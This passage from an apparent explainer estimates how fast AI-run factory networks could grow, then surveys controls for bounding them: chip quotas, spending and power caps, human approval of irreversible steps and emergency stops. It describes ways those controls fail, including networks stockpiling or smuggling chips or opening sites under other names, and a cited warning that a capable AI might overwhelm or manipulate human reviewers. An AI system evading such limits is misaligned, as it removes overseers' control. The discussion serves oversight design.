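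Cheaper, less durable equipment could matter more. The yearly cost of owning a machine is roughly

price × (interest rate + share that wears out each year).

Faster growth can make cheaper, less durable machines the better choice. Suppose one haul truck costs $1 million and loses 5 percent of its value a year, while a flimsier one costs $800,000 and loses 12.5 percent. At today's real interest rate of about 5 percent, the durable truck costs $100,000 a year in interest and lost value, and the flimsy one costs $140,000. In an economy growing at 0.7 a year, the money tied up in a truck could have earned 70 percent elsewhere, so the durable truck costs $750,000 a year and the flimsy one $660,000. Nobody knows how far companies could reduce their capital needs this way. Binder thinks a 10 percent cut is probably conservative, but his higher figures are estimates from the AI model Claude and aren't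 based on measurements.

Finally, Binder considers bringing back old production methods. American industry has spent seventy years replacing workers with machines, so it now ties up more capital for each unit of output, and its maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947. Once robots make labour cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers may be a better choice than a modern one with five workers and far more machinery. Binder compared 97 industries across some of the years between 1947 and 2017 and used a program to pick the methods that gave the fastest growth. Choosing a method from one year also means using that year's suppliers, so a 1972 aluminium smelter needs 1972 builders and law firms.

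Countries that use more labour today may offer similar methods. Binder wrote in the comments on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* that he expected China's economy to allow somewhat faster growth than America's for this reason, but he couldn't find reliable data.

| What changes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast construction only | 0.68 | 12 months |
| No offices or other overhead for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
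| The same, plus old methods for goods such as metals and electricity | 1.12 | 7 months |
| No overhead, best practice, short-lived equipment and more robots in place of other machines | 1.28–1.41 | 6 months |
| No overhead, best practice, short-lived equipment and old methods for all 97 industries | 1.69–1.84 | 5 months |

The last row is the least certain because Binder had to use inflation-adjusted prices to compare machinery across decades. Steel is easier to compare, since a tonne from 1947 is much like a tonne from 2017.

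All these figures assume that the economy burns fossil fuels and reinvests everything. If people consumed a little under half of the potential growth, as in Binder's earlier example, the four to eight months would become roughly eight to fifteen.

Construction delays also reduce how much each further improvement adds to growth. With an average wait of three and a half months, the delay formula from the baseline calculation gives a growth rate of 0.59 for capital that produces 0.7 of its own value a year. Making the capital four times as productive raises the growth rate to 1.71, less than three times as much.

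### Learning by making more

Binder leaves out the savings that usually come with larger volume. Economists describe these with an experience curve, in which the cost of a product falls by the same percentage every time the total number ever made doubles. If it takes *d* doublings to halve the cost, then after production has grown by a factor of *x*,

cost = starting cost × *x*^(−1/*d*).

With *d* = 3, each doubling cuts the cost by 21 percent.

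When robots and the machines that make them cost half as much, the same effort produces twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar had no trustworthy curve for robots, so they looked at other industries. In the studies they cite, *d* is between 1 and 10 for chemicals, between 1 and 2.5 for hardware and about 3 for the whole economy. Computer chips are a well-known exception, at only 0.2. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

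Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first one would take a year at the starting growth rate. If costs fall continuously as robots multiply, the number of robots follows

d*x*/d*t* = 0.693 × *x*^(4/3),

and reaches *x* times its starting value after 4.33 × (1 − *x*^(−1/3)) years.

| Robots, as a multiple of the start | Years since the start | Doubling time at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 months |
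| 8 | 2.2 | 6 months |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3 months |
| 512 | 3.8 | 6 weeks |
| 4,096 | 4.1 | 3 weeks |

The first eightfold increase takes more than two years, and the fourth takes about three months. After 4.3 years the formula gives an infinite number of robots, so something it leaves out must slow growth before then. The formula reaches infinity after 1.4 years if cost halves with every doubling, and after 7.2 years if cost halves with every five doublings.

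This calculation leaves out construction delays, among other things. If factories still took an average of three and a half months to start work, the doubling time at 512 times the original number would be about three months instead of six weeks. Learning might shorten the delays too, but experience with pouring concrete doesn't halve the time it takes to set.

Industry could also run out of room to expand, which would limit how much it learns from building more robots. Davidson and Hadshar count fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots built so far, and estimate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion. After a billionfold increase in robots, the doubling time would be a few hours in their middle estimate and less than a second in their most aggressive one.

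The billionfold increase is misleading, because robots also need steel, power stations and factories, which industry has already made in enormous quantities. A footnote in the Forethought note puts the possible rise in world energy use at only 1,000- to 10,000-fold, or ten to thirteen doublings. If the rest of industry grows in step with energy use and costs halve every three doublings, the doubling time falls from a year to between two and a half and five weeks. If costs halve every five doublings, it falls to only two or three months. Davidson and Hadshar accept that other equipment whose costs fall more slowly could slow the growth in robots.

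### Better software, better chips, more chip factories

AI can also improve machines through research, and each improvement might speed up the next. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three such feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train AI, and the improved AI finds still better ways. Training a leading model takes about three months, so this loop could repeat several times a year. In the chip design loop, AI improves the chips it runs on, but manufacturers need months to adapt their factories and many more to make a large stock of new chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the chip factories. A new chip factory takes years to build.

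A loop accelerates by itself only if doubling the effort put into it more than doubles the result. For software, Davidson and colleagues estimate that doubling the research effort gives 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If AI does all the research and the amount of research grows in step with the quality of the software, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the previous one, where *r* is the number of output doublings per doubling of effort. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the one before. At 0.4, it takes 2.8 times as long, and progress soon slows to a crawl. The range therefore covers both an explosion and a fizzle, and Davidson and colleagues put the odds of acceleration at about 50 percent.

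They put the odds at 65 percent for chip design and 80 percent for chip production. Production has the highest odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones without any new ideas, so even a small improvement in robot technology makes growth accelerate. Poorer ores could cancel the improvement, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. With all three loops running, the odds rise to 90 percent. These are rough judgements, and they exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles.

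Cheaper computing would do little for a mine or a steel mill directly. In Binder's baseline, paying for all the robots and computers lowers the growth rate by only 0.06, so free chips could raise it by no more than that. Industry would gain much more if smarter AI designed better machines or found ways to build factories faster. In the fastest scenario that Davidson and colleagues consider plausible, software improves enormously within months, and the resulting AI shortens chipmaking delays before the slower loops get going. In their gradual scenario, AI progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, because it has to wait for factories.

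The economists Trammell and Korinek also distinguish copying from improvement. They find that machines able to replicate themselves would raise growth dramatically, and that self-improvement would speed up this rise but might not cause it alone.

### Power from plastic film

An economy that gave up fossil fuels would gain little from better factories unless it also had better power plants. Before accounting for construction delays, removing offices and other overhead raises Binder's growth rate from 0.79 to 1.15 a year with fossil fuels, but only from 0.45 to 0.48 with today's solar technology, because the economy has to put so much of its output into solar plants. The solar comparison is rough because Binder specified the plants differently in the two calculations, but the contrast is large.

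He measures the problem by the energy payback time, the time a power plant takes to produce the energy that went into building it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if all the energy goes into making more panels, their number can grow by at most about 10 percent a day, so doubling takes at least a week. Today's solar plants have a payback time of about 1.6 years. This counts the energy needed to make and assemble their parts, but not to build the factories that make those parts.

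He then designs a solar system for a fast-growing economy. The panel is a plastic film with two very thin light-absorbing layers, weighing about 100 grams per square metre. Robots roll it out on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. It has to last only one year instead of the usual twenty-five. The whole system, including iron-based batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, generates as much energy as it took to make in about ten days, again not counting the factories.

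If we include the factories and the time materials spend in processing, the shortest possible doubling time is 16 days. It stays between about ten days and a month across Binder's four designs, with and without batteries and long power lines, even if every transfer of materials takes twelve days.

This calculation gives a limit only for the growth of the power supply. Binder thinks the long supply chains behind robots and chips may slow growth more, and they are harder to analyse from basic physics. If energy cost nothing and everything else stayed the same, growth would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. His design also depends on unproven parts. Nobody makes this kind of double-layer film on a large scale, and researchers have run the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year.

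### Fruit flies and rats

Some animals copy themselves this fast. Davidson and colleagues point out that a fruit fly kept at 29 °C grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay 100 eggs a day. If half the eggs hatch into females, each female produces 50 daughters a day after a seven-day delay. The formula for construction delays then gives a doubling time of 1.1 days.

How quickly flies grow up affects their doubling time more than how many eggs they lay. If they laid twice as many eggs, their doubling time would shorten by only about a tenth, but if they grew up in half the time, it would shorten by more than 40 percent. Similarly, a factory network near its speed limit would gain more from opening factories sooner than from making each one more productive.

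Flies are too weak to do much, so the Forethought note also considers rats, which double in about six weeks in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest time in which robots could double their numbers. They also expect smaller machines to copy themselves faster, partly because small objects have more surface for their weight and can take in material more quickly.

The comparison shows that physics allows something with a brain, senses and moving parts to double in a day. But the fly has low closure, in the engineers' terms, because it eats sugar and protein that other organisms have made. A factory network has to start with rock. Algae need only light, air, water and a few minerals, and the fastest double within hours, but Binder notes that they can't generate electricity or hold up a large structure.

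A fly also makes only flies, whereas a useful network would have to produce bearings, cables, furnaces and lorries as well as copies of itself. Davidson and colleagues concede that nobody can load new software into a fly's brain, and that general-purpose chips may take longer to make. But flies did not evolve to be the fastest possible factories, so machines might copy themselves faster. The analogy therefore shows that rapid copying is physically possible, but it gives little reason to favour a two-day limit over a two-month one.

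### Tests that take a year

Simulation can only partly predict how a new machine will work in the physical world. It is good at predicting how a known material bends or heats up, because engineers know the equations, but much worse at predicting wear, corrosion and the effects of dirt, which depend on details nobody has measured. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to master chip research later than software, partly because hardware experiments have to be done physically.

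Suppose a new haul truck takes eight months to design and four to test. If AI does the design work in a week, development takes a little over four months, which is almost three times as fast. If simulation also replaces three quarters of the testing, development takes about five weeks, which is nearly ten times as fast. Simulation can save this much on some parts, as it did for the crushed barrels in the laboratory experiments described earlier, but some other tests take time that neither software nor robots can shorten. Finding out whether a plastic film survives a year of weather means leaving it outside for a year. A bigger industry can test a thousand films at once and get a more reliable answer, but it still has to wait. Ageing the film faster with heat and strong light would make the result less certain, as accelerated ageing does for batteries.

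If simulation can't replace such tests, Binder's estimate for known methods mostly holds. Removing offices and using old methods for basic goods would still give a doubling time of about seven months. Flimsier equipment would need testing, so the five-month figure is more doubtful.

The learning estimate changes much more. Past experience curves already include physical testing, but companies had years to absorb the lessons of each doubling. Davidson and Hadshar think robot technology now doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If testing limited efficiency gains to one doubling every four years, an industry that started with a one-year doubling time would grow 55-fold in four years and would then be doubling every six months. On the three-doublings curve, it would grow about 2,300-fold in the same period and would then be doubling every four weeks. With no improvement, it would grow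 16-fold.

The software loop could continue, since most of its experiments run on computers, but chip design would still have to wait for test chips. If the solar film failed, an economy without fossil fuels would have to use panels more like today's. It would then grow at 0.48 a year, doubling about every 17 months. The biological limit would not change, because it concerns what machines could do after all the testing is finished.

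A company racing its competitors might not wait for the results. If its solar films doubled in number every 16 days, fewer than one in 2,000 would be more than six months old. A fault that took six months to appear would show up first in those few films, and by then all the others could have it too.

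## What would slow the growth?

A weather test that takes a year is a weak link, a task that limits total output however much the other tasks improve. Suppose a company needs 100 days to develop a machine, and 5 of them go on a test that nobody can shorten. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the other 95 days shrink to 9.5. The whole job takes 14.5 days, which is 6.9 times as fast as before. Even if everything else took no time at all, the job would still take 5 days, so it could never go more than 20 times as fast. If a share *f* of the work stays the same and the rest becomes *x* times faster, then

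speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*x*).

Economists disagree about how much such links would hold back an automated economy. Industry would also have to get started, obtain the parts it can't make, persuade companies to adopt the machines and find a use for the output. Some of these obstacles would only delay growth, while others would lower its rate or stop it.

### What past automation suggests

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the most detailed case for slow growth. It treats the economy as a long list of necessary tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Switching a task from people to machines saves nothing at first, because the switch happens when both cost the same. The gain comes later, as machines improve faster than people.

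Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, to measure how well more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0, the tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, and at 1 or above, no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.5, citing the share of income that American businesses spend on computers, which fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent even though computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily have replaced other things, businesses would probably have spent a growing share on them.

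Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share *s* of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

When *σ* is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and the formula matches the speed-up formula with costs in place of time. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent. All work that people could do remotely on a computer accounts for roughly a third, and automating it perfectly would raise output by 50 percent. Spread over ten years, that would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, and the boost would then fade. The result depends heavily on *σ*. If *σ* were 0.75, the same automation would multiply output by 3.4.

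Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future based on the American economy since 1950. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. By its estimates, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Productivity grew about 5 percentage points a year faster on automated tasks than on tasks done by people. Research also consists of tasks, so automation speeds up the search for ideas that improve the machines.

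They considered three futures. In one, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In another, 3 percent of tasks always need people, and growth eventually drops to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the middle case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth still explodes. The three are almost indistinguishable for the next 75 years. The table shows the middle case, with and without an extra 25 percent boost to research productivity from AI.

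| Year | Growth per year | Income compared with the old trend | Growth with better research | Income with better research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 1.8% | 1.04 times | 2.7% | 1.22 times |
| 2060 | 2.4% | 1.19 times | 3.6% | 1.73 times |
| 2080 | 3.1% | 1.55 times | 4.9% | 3.05 times |
| 2100 | 4.3% | 2.45 times | 7.3% | 7.71 times |

Growth accelerates slowly because the feedback is weak. In a simplified version of the model, the growth rate rises with income to the power of 0.4, so income has to increase almost sixfold before the growth rate doubles. Starting from growth of 1.4 percent a year, income would become infinite only after 1/(0.4 × 0.014) years, or nearly 180 years.

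These numbers are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti call their reliance on ChatGPT the weakest part of the work. In the January version, freezing automation at its 1950 level would have eliminated all productivity growth since then. If machines had taken over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the freeze would have eliminated 45 percent of that growth. By February, they attributed around half of past growth to automation, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their talk. In March, they put the gap between machines and people at 3 percentage points or more instead of 5.

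What each calculation assumes about automation matters more than these revisions. On ChatGPT's figures, the list of tasks that still needed people shrank by about 1.7 percent a year after 1950. Binder asks what happens once AI can do all the work in industry, so the two calculations can both be right. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links, but the assumed speed of automation seems at least as important. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider, but he expects at least 30 percent because he thinks automation will come sooner.

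If the list of tasks that need people gradually shrinks, weak links delay rapid growth for decades. If some essential task always needs people, it eventually slows growth to the pace at which people improve. Weak links limit harm less than they limit growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that damage to a single link can be very costly, so an AI system that is superhuman at one task, such as hacking, could be dangerous long before it makes people rich.

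### Could the freed workers fill the gap?

Binder sees the same 20-fold limit as a reason to expect rapid growth. If people still have to do one task in 20, workers replaced by machines elsewhere can move to those tasks. Production can then grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, and he thinks AI will probably have learned the remaining tasks by then.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of arguments on both sides, gives formulas for output with and without workers changing jobs. With *σ* at one third, which makes weak links limit output more than Jones and Tonetti assume, automating 95 percent of tasks raises output 4.5-fold if everyone stays in the same job. If workers can move freely between jobs, output rises 89-fold, 20 times as much.

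Growth could reach its limit sooner if few displaced workers retrain for the jobs robots can't do. Suppose a mining region employs 1,000 people, and robots learn to do every job except those of 50 high-voltage electricians. Output can grow 20-fold only if all 950 other workers become electricians. If a fifth of them do, there will be 240 electricians, and output can grow only 4.8-fold. An industry that doubles its output every year would reach the 4.8-fold limit in 2.3 years, compared with 4.3 years for the 20-fold limit.

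Training makes the problem worse. If an apprenticeship takes four years, the region will have only its original 50 electricians for those four years, and output can't double in that period unless they spend their time differently. AI could shorten the training by guiding people through repairs, and trainees could do the simpler parts early. But somebody would still have to decide when a trainee could safely work alone.

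Location matters more for some jobs than others. Rio Tinto's controllers already supervise distant trucks from Perth, so an office worker in Perth could retrain for that job without moving. But a mechanic has to go to the mine to repair a broken gearbox. Many of the workers AI would free live in cities far from any mine, and some would need a visa to reach one.

Binder's reply therefore works well for tasks that most people can learn in weeks and do from anywhere. Where growth depends on skilled on-site work, it could stall for years while people train or robots improve. It would stop only if neither training nor better robots ever provided enough skilled labor.

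### Starting from today's economy

Even in an economy with no weak links, the initial mix of machines would slow growth. America makes a lot of consumer goods but few of the machines that make other machines.

Suppose an economy owns $1,000 billion of machines, a tenth of which wear out each year, and makes $120 billion of new ones a year. After replacements, its stock grows by $20 billion, or 2 percent, in the first year. As in the earlier economy of machines and steel, it takes $1.25 of machines to produce $1 of new machines a year. If all the spare machines go to machine makers and their steel mills, the output of new machines rises by 75 percent in three years, but the total stock rises by only 11 percent. The stock takes 6.7 years to double for the first time and about two years to double again.

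Binder modelled this transition for 71 American industries. He assumed that AI and robots could do all the work from the start and that consumption could not fall below today's level. He used a program to choose how much each industry should invest to reach the fastest-growing mix as early as possible. In the model, machinery and metals doubled within months, because America makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth would require.

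Electricity output took about four years to double and another two to double again. The electricity industry is already large, so the economy has less spare capacity to redirect to it, and each additional unit of power needs a lot of equipment. If plants ran day and night and new ones started operating immediately, the first doubling would take 2.4 years. With a half-year construction delay and half of output going into investment, it would take 4.3 years. Even with a one-year delay and only 30 percent invested, it would take less than seven years.

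Investing more than about 70 percent of output wouldn't speed up the transition, because machine makers couldn't expand any faster. Breaking up existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, because most of them are in use and many of the rest, such as houses, are little help in building a factory. Factories might even hire more people at first, and prices of physical goods would rise as investors competed for machinery.

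The transition delays rapid growth but doesn't lower the economy's eventual growth rate. Four years may be optimistic, though, because the program assumes perfect knowledge of what every industry will need, and real investors would sometimes build the wrong factories.

### The last few percent of the parts

A network smaller than the whole economy also depends on outside suppliers. NASA's 1980 design for a lunar factory was an extreme case, because anything the factory couldn't make would have to come from Earth.

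Suppose a factory weighs 100 tons and can make 96 percent of its own mass, the top of the range in the cited studies. Each copy then needs 4 tons from Earth, so rockets delivering 100 tons a year can supply 25 new factories a year. The number of factories doubles every year until there are about 25, then rises by only 25 a year. Going from 100 to 200 takes four years, and going from 200 to 400 takes eight. If engineers raised the share made on site to 98 percent, the factories would get just one more doubling before deliveries limited their growth again.

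On Earth, suppliers can expand too, so in the long run a network grows about as fast as the supply of the scarcest part it can't replace. Advanced chips are a strong candidate for that part, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones.

Binder considers the problem small. He says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't significantly affect growth, though in his own figures it cut the growth rate by about two fifths.

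Cost is also a poor guide when buyers can't get more chips at any price. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres account for 0.5 percent of output. If the amount of computing stays fixed while everything else grows 100-fold, total output still grows 67-fold with *σ* at 0.5, so the shortage hardly matters at first. But if every robot needs a fixed amount of computing, output can't grow at all once companies have no more chips to divert from other uses. The actual effect is probably between these extremes, because engineers can write more efficient software or use older chips for simpler jobs.

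Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. If the human brain does as much computation as the higher estimates suggest, the figure would be about 10 million. The world has made many more chips since then, and Erdil and Besiroglu expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years.

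A chip shortage could slow invention as well as production, because AI companies use much of their computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that if smarter AI can't make up for a lack of experiments, a shortage of computing will slow research. A chip shortage would therefore lower the growth rate to roughly the rate at which chipmakers can expand, but it wouldn't stop growth, because industry can build more chip factories.

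### Slow adoption

Companies may take a long time to adopt machines that already work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came after they redesigned their buildings, reorganised production and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. Companies are also cautious where a mistake could kill someone.

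Some economists expect very small effects. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. His figure falls below 0.53 percent once he allows for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. Binder criticises a widely cited forecast of this sort for, in effect, assuming that AI's abilities will stay at their 2023 level.

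Driverless haul trucks give some support to both sides. Komatsu's largest driverless trucks spread slowly over nearly two decades, but the number of driverless haul trucks in China has recently risen very fast.

Binder expects AI that can do a whole job to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains. An employer wouldn't have to redesign a factory for a robot that could do the work as it's done now. This seems right for general-purpose robots, but today's machines still need mapped roads and identical parts.

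Rapid growth doesn't require most companies to adopt the machines, either. Suppose investors put a share *s* of today's national output into a separate automated industry every year, and this industry also reinvests everything it makes. If it grows at a rate *g* and needs *k* dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, it matches the existing economy after

(1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*) years.

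With *g* = 0.6 and *k* = 3, investing 13 percent of national output, about what America now spends on physical capital, gives 4.5 years. Investing only 0.1 percent gives 12.5 years. Binder's calculation gives about five and twelve years. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 therefore adds only about eight years.

The formula assumes that the new industry can buy whatever it needs and that AI can already do all its work. If both assumptions hold, slow adoption elsewhere only delays growth. But if AI still needs decades of adjustment in each new workplace, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the automated industry has to wait for that adjustment too.

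### Who would want the output?

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Tenfold growth takes only about 3.3 doublings, so an economy that doubled every 18 months would grow tenfold in about five years.

Demand could also run short much earlier. A family that needs a house can't buy one if its members have lost their jobs to robots and have no other income. Companies might run out of paying customers while most of the world was still poor, unless governments distributed the proceeds or many people owned shares in the machines.

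But industry could keep growing without those customers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes an economy in which machines make more machines without human labour, while making consumer goods still requires workers. The number of machines can then grow rapidly even if people's consumption rises slowly. Scott Alexander doubted that anyone would deliberately pay for machines that only make more machines, but a government might do so if it feared a neighbouring country's factories.

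Limited demand would slow growth if owners invested mainly to sell to people. It would stop growth only if neither the owners nor the states they live in had another reason to want more machines.

### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu rated nine objections to what they call explosive growth, in which world output rises by more than 30 percent a year and so doubles in less than about 2.6 years. The middle column gives their estimate of the chance that each objection would prevent such growth. The last column shows what would happen to physical growth if the objection were correct.

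| Objection | Chance of preventing explosive growth | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | Delay, or a stop if almost every country keeps the restrictions |
| Land, energy or other inputs can't expand fast enough | 10–33% | Lower rate, and eventually a stop |
| AI learns some tasks much later than others | 10–33% | Delay |
| People can't trust AI to work alone | 10–33% | Delay, or a stop if this never changes |
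| Research becomes harder than expected | 1–10% | Lower rate |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Under 1% | None |
| People prefer some goods and services from other people | 1–10% | Lower rate, mainly for those goods and services |
| Earlier inventions didn't accelerate growth | 1–10% | None directly, since this is only a reason for doubt |
| The laws of physics limit production | 1–10% | A stop, but only after enormous growth |

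If the four objections rated at 10 to 33 percent were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be between 34 and 80 percent. But they are probably linked, because AI clever enough to overcome one bottleneck is more likely to overcome the others. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth is about as likely as not if AI that can do most or all work arrives this century.

By their threshold, an obstacle that cut growth from 100 to 40 percent a year wouldn't count as preventing explosive growth, but it would give inspectors twice as long between doublings.

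A limited supply of land can slow growth without stopping it. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, land and other resources whose supply can't grow account for 5 percent of output. In the long run, the economy then grows at 20 times the rate of technical progress, so if technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent. If technology stops improving, growth eventually stops.

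The objection about trust includes the slowdown from keeping people in charge. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which people keep a quarter of tasks because AI isn't reliable enough to do them. With *σ* at one third and workers free to move to those tasks, automating the rest raises output eightfold. For growth to count as explosive, that increase would have to happen within about eight years.

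When growth faces several obstacles, delays that come one after another add up. If five years of slow adoption were followed by a four-year first doubling, the second doubling would start at least nine years from now. Limits on the growth rate don't add up in this way, because industry can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing essential input. If chip production can grow by 25 percent a year and electricity by 40 percent, and neither can replace the other, industry grows by about 25 percent. Building power stations faster would not raise that rate, and ending the chip shortage would raise it only to 40 percent.

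## Which technical limits could keep such a network bounded?

An unplanned chip shortage could hold an automated industry to 25 percent growth a year. People could also create a shortage on purpose, cap spending by the network's software, or require a signature before every blast at a mine. Each limit needs a quantity to measure, a level that triggers it, and someone with the power to act. Mines and stock exchanges have used some of these limits for years, but most limits for networks of AI agents are still only proposals.

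### A part the network can't make

Around 2000, the Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology, published safety guidelines for self-replicating machines. They were written for molecule-sized machines, but much of the advice would also suit robots and factories. The guidelines recommend making every machine depend on a fuel or an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature, so that it can't copy itself without outside supplies. Designers can also give machines expiry dates, make them wait for broadcast instructions before copying themselves, and encrypt their plans so that a copying error makes the plans unreadable instead of slightly different.

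In the truck example, the controlled part might be a chip that every robot needs. Suppose the network has 1,000 robots and could double their number every year, but only one licensed plant makes the chips, and it supplies 1,000 a year.

| Year | Robots with unlimited chips | Robots with 1,000 new chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
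| 4 | 16,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 6,000 |

After *t* years there are 1,000 × 2^*t* robots without the limit and 1,000 × (1 + *t*) with it. With the limit, the first doubling still takes one year, but the second takes two and the third takes four.

Inspectors only have to count chips, which is much easier than understanding what the robots are doing. Whoever sets the plant's quota can tighten it. The quota fails if the network has stockpiled chips, buys smuggled ones or learns to make its own. If it learned to make them after five years, its 6,000 robots could become 32,000 in another 2.4 years, so the quota would have delayed its growth by only 2.4 years. The plant also earns money on every chip, which gives its owners a reason to ask for a higher quota.

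Chips that expire would give people more control. If each lasted five years, 1,000 new chips a year could keep only 5,000 robots running, and the fleet would shrink if deliveries stopped. But a fire at the chip plant would also stop deliveries, which could be disastrous for a city that depended on the robots.

### Caps on orders, spending and construction

A company can cap how much money its purchasing agent commits each week. The payment system adds up the orders and rejects any that would exceed the cap, which a finance manager can raise. The cap and the running total must be stored in a system that the agent can't edit.

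In the earlier supply chain, a 1 percent rise in truck sales raised ore orders by 27 percent. If no company could order more than 5 percent above the previous week's amount, ore orders would rise by only 5 percent in the first week. But orders that grow 5 percent a week multiply by 12.6 in a year (1.05^52), so a weekly cap alone does little to limit growth, and each company needs a yearly cap as well. If customers want more trucks, somebody has to raise both caps, and if a manager approves every increase, the caps only delay growth briefly.

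Spending caps also miss trade that needs no money, such as swapping steel for mining robots. A cap on construction can cover this by limiting floor space, production lines or electrical power. Power is convenient to limit because the grid operator already meters it. A factory with a 50-megawatt connection can't draw 100 megawatts from the grid, whatever its accounts show. It could still install its own solar panels, open a second site under another company's name or get more output from each megawatt, so inspections are still needed.

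In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose similar quotas for software. The system would isolate any agent that took over too much computing power or created new agents too quickly, and would restrict its resources. Agents would also deposit money before a high-risk task and lose it if they acted maliciously or negligently. The deposit could compensate people for damage, such as a polluted well, but would not repair it.

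### Approval before steps that are hard to undo

Some actions should require human approval, whatever they cost. In the truck network, these include blasting rock, draining an aquifer, signing a ten-year contract and starting a new production line. The software would have to wait until a named person approved them.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an oversight layer that detects when somebody should step in and lets that person reject the action or give the agent more information. The paper also discusses rollbacks, which undo an action, as when a bank reverses a payment. But rollbacks can't undo physical harm, and easy rollbacks may make owners less careful. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on irreversible steps.

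Engineers have limited time to check plans. If a proper check of a blast plan takes 15 minutes, one engineer can do 24 in six hours. If the network doubled every year, 24 plans a day would become 768 after five years. To check them all, the mine would need 32 engineers, or one engineer would have to spend only about 28 seconds on each plan.

People are also more likely to miss a danger when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one in 100 did. If one in 100 plans were dangerous, an engineer who checked 24 plans a day and missed 30 percent of the dangerous ones would let one through about every 14 working days.

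Doctors face a similar problem with computerised drug warnings. Van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of these warnings. Many were irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable, but frequent false alarms make it easier to dismiss a real one.

The number of approvals a reviewer can safely handle depends on the job, but a company can measure it for its own reviewers. Airports insert images of fictional weapons among real X-rays to check whether screeners notice them. A mine could add blast plans with known faults to those its engineers review, and give the engineers fewer plans if they missed too many of the faults.

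Software could also filter the requests. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI overseers watch every transaction, a second automated system put suspicious ones on hold and gather evidence, and human experts decide the hardest cases. If the overseers flagged 1,000 of 100,000 daily transactions and the second system settled 950 of them, people would have 50 to decide. But nobody would review a dangerous transaction that the overseers missed. *Distributional AGI Safety* also warns that a highly capable system might try to overwhelm or manipulate the human reviewers.

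### Emergency stops and separate zones

Unlike approval, which comes before an action, an emergency stop interrupts one that has already begun. ISO 17757, the international safety standard for autonomous mining and earth-moving machines, combines stopping systems with separate zones whose entrances the mine controls. Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi mine, described earlier, works this way, with safety buffers around vehicles and red stop buttons for people.

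A buffer has to be longer than the distance a truck needs to stop:

distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*),

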